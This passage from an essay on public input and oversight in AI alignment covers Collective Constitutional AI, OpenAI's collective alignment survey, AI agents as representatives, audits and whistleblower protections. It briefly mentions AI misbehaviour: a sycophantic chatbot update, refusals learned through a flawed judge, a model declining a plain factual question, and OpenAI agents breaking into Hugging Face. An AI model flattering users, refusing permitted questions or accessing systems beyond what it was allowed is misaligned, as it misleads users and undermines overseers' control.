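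To choose among the rest, they first sorted the voters into groups with similar opinions. The software found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then scored each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the pass mark at 0.723. Since neither share can be more than 1, a statement needed support from at least 72 per cent of each group, or about 85 per cent if it was equally popular in both.

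*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because the larger group could not impose a principle that the smaller one disliked. But a principle could still be adopted even if more than a quarter of one group rejected it. The vote also didn't measure how much each principle mattered to people, so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one.

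Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They didn't ask voters what the model should do when two principles conflict, and left that to the model.

### What the new constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Few studies of who controls AI include such a close comparison.

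| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School maths | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 times in 100. The abstract describes the models as equivalent on harmlessness, but the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored slightly better, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The results table labels this score "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.

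The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, race and disability. The test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether a model relies on a stereotype. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on access may explain why bias about disability fell more than most other kinds.

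The emphasis on impartiality may also explain why the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion than the model with Anthropic's constitution, across the whole spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. The public's model declined to give an opinion more often. Voters may have wanted this, since people can hold strong views without wanting a chatbot to repeat them. But when someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

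Huang and colleagues measured an effect on behaviour, but had no direct test of whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier work had not investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The comparison also can't show that public authorship made the difference. If Anthropic's staff had written the same sentences, training would have produced the same model. The public contributed a different choice of sentences and a better claim that the choice was fair.

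Anthropic kept the final say. The researchers decided whom to ask, which statements to remove and how many to keep, and the vote did not oblige the company to use the result in a product. In 2024 Anthropic did add a principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices, rather than writing principles. Ranking gave them something concrete to judge, since people who agree that a chatbot should be "fair" may disagree about a particular answer. But OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants couldn't raise a subject the company had left out.

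OpenAI then gave a reasoning model the Model Spec and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI warns that the model had already learned from data about human preferences. It might therefore have agreed with people even without the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without it would show how much of the agreement came from the Model Spec.

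The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, partly with the help of AI, and internal reviewers decided which to accept. The researchers didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

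LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off a decision.

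OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the survey participants on political targeting. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt sees a single request for a persuasive message and may find it harmless. The danger comes from millions of such messages, which the survey didn't cover. A group with more time and information might have reached OpenAI's conclusion by itself, but OpenAI collected the public's views and then applied its own.

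OpenAI has published no test of whether the new wording changed its models' answers. A better rule affects users only once training, testing and release decisions follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, for example, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update of April 2025.

### AI agents as representatives

Surveys are slow, and few people have time to study every question about AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could speak for people instead. All eight researchers work at or with Google DeepMind. In their main experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion themselves, by sending an agent that had interviewed them, or by giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone.

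Most people preferred to take part themselves. But being represented by an agent achieved 68% of the gain in satisfaction that direct discussion had over the single system, and 82% of the gain in fairness. In the direct discussions, one person talked to four AI agents, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a meeting of people.

Feeling fairly treated is different from having equal influence. In an earlier experiment with nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions at random and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted:

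similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group splits it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80. People got closer to what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. In a real process, people who knew these tricks or could pay for a better model might have an advantage without the others noticing.

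Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. They measured satisfaction, perceived fairness and influence over a policy, but did not train a model on the results.

### Can a fair process settle whose values count?

These projects share an idea that Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has defended since 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, he argued that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle* (2025), which he wrote with Geoff Keeling, develops this into an account of what AI systems should be aligned with.

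Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces, because people can accept those principles even if they would have chosen differently. They reject two popular alternatives, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both lack the right kind of justification and give too little guidance when a system works in many settings and affects several parties. For example, if a landlord asks a chatbot to draft a letter that puts off a repair, the landlord's intention is clear, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot owes the tenant, and helping one may harm the other.

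LaCroix replies that a fair process mainly helps to settle whose purposes count. The agreed principles may still become a poor proxy in training, and participants may be unable to find out what the company did with their decision.

Collective Constitutional AI illustrates both problems. Voters wanted answers to be "as unbiased and objective as possible", but during training a model judged which answers met that description. If that model wrongly rated refusals as unbiased, the chatbot would learn to refuse, however fairly people had voted. Few of the voters could have detected such an error, though the researchers published the voting data, which made that part of the process much easier to check.

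Gabriel can accept all this without giving up his view, because he is describing the right goal, and a goal can be right even if engineers fail to reach it. LaCroix's objection is stronger against a company that treats a fair vote as proof that its model is aligned.

Another of LaCroix's objections does threaten the target itself. He doubts that any real process can be fully fair, because some participants will always have more power, expertise and information. The simulated discussions, in which pushier agents got more of what they wanted, give this some support. But unequal influence is a reason to improve the process rather than abandon it. A company that consults nobody still chooses whose values count, and it gives the people it affects less influence than even a flawed consultation would.

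### Outside inspectors

A fair vote doesn't show whether a company followed the result, so other attempts focus on inspection. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 relies on annual audits. In 2026, some companies also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company instead of testing its models from a distance.

A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, but is less suited to the models themselves. If a company updates its chatbot every two weeks, an auditor who tests only the current version once a year will see one version in 26. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update within a week, and xAI changed Grok's instructions at least five times in half a month. An auditor could still have asked xAI for a record of who approved each change, and an embedded evaluator might have seen the changes as they happened.

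Inspectors' access to evidence matters as much as how often they visit. An inspector who saw only the formal test results for OpenAI's April 2025 update would probably have approved it, because the warnings came from the staff's informal impressions.

Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and, under business pressure, argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, and Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences. Fatal crashes followed. Outside reviewers who rely on evidence chosen by the company can miss the safety problems they are supposed to find.

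An auditor that a company chooses and pays may be less independent, because it has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. Since there are few large AI developers, a specialist auditor could also depend on one or two of them for much of its income, as the contractors that supply raters often do. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee charged to the companies. Embedded evaluators also rely on the company's building and computer accounts, so their independence depends partly on who can end their access.

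Outside reviewers who find a fault may have no power to get it fixed. Those who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, for example, had not verified the company's fixes. A stronger arrangement would let reviewers repeat the test and publish the result, or require a regulator's approval before the company continued. Voluntary commitments, such as the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped, are also easier to withdraw than legal duties.

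Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical of audits than LaCroix, who values them for spreading information. They count model-focused auditing among the AI industry's "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning practices that companies follow without considering how they lead to safer results. They also warn that organisations can start treating risk management as an end in itself. An audit would fit this description if it only confirmed that a company has a safety policy, but not if the auditors found a gap in monitoring and later checked that the company had fixed it.

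No published study has measured whether audits or embedded evaluators change how AI models behave. Comparing companies that invite outside scrutiny with those that don't would be misleading, because the first group may already be more careful. A law that required audits of some developers before others could allow a better comparison. Researchers could give both groups' models the same tests before and after the audits began. If both groups' models improved equally, the audits would probably not be the reason.

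### Staff who speak up

Employees often know about a fault before inspectors do, but they may not be free to disclose it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from these terms.

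Agreements like these can hide evidence that outsiders need to judge whether a company keeps its promises. For example, most of the people who described the Superalignment team's shortage of compute spoke only anonymously. Readers can't easily judge an anonymous source's motives, and a company can dismiss the account as gossip.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for telling managers or the authorities about a serious danger. Contracts can't remove this protection. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell those who use it how they are responding.

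The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it mainly concerns catastrophes, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An OpenAI tester who thought a chatbot had become too flattering would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor's worker in Nairobi who noticed that a product was recording people undressing. The law protects reports to officials and managers but does not give employees a right to speak to journalists.

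Staff can also speak out together, as AI company employees did in July 2026 with the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A joint letter makes it harder to single out one person for punishment. Nobody has to reveal a secret to sign it, but that also means it usually tells outsiders less than a detailed account of one bad decision would. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but its agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so the timing doesn't show that the letter made a difference.

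Nobody has measured whether protecting staff who speak up changes a model's behaviour. This would be hard to measure, because a warning that is heeded may prevent the fault it predicted. Kroll and colleagues list cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster, and recommend that organisations reward people who habitually look for problems. That would go further than a ban on retaliation, which protects employees who speak up but doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they say.
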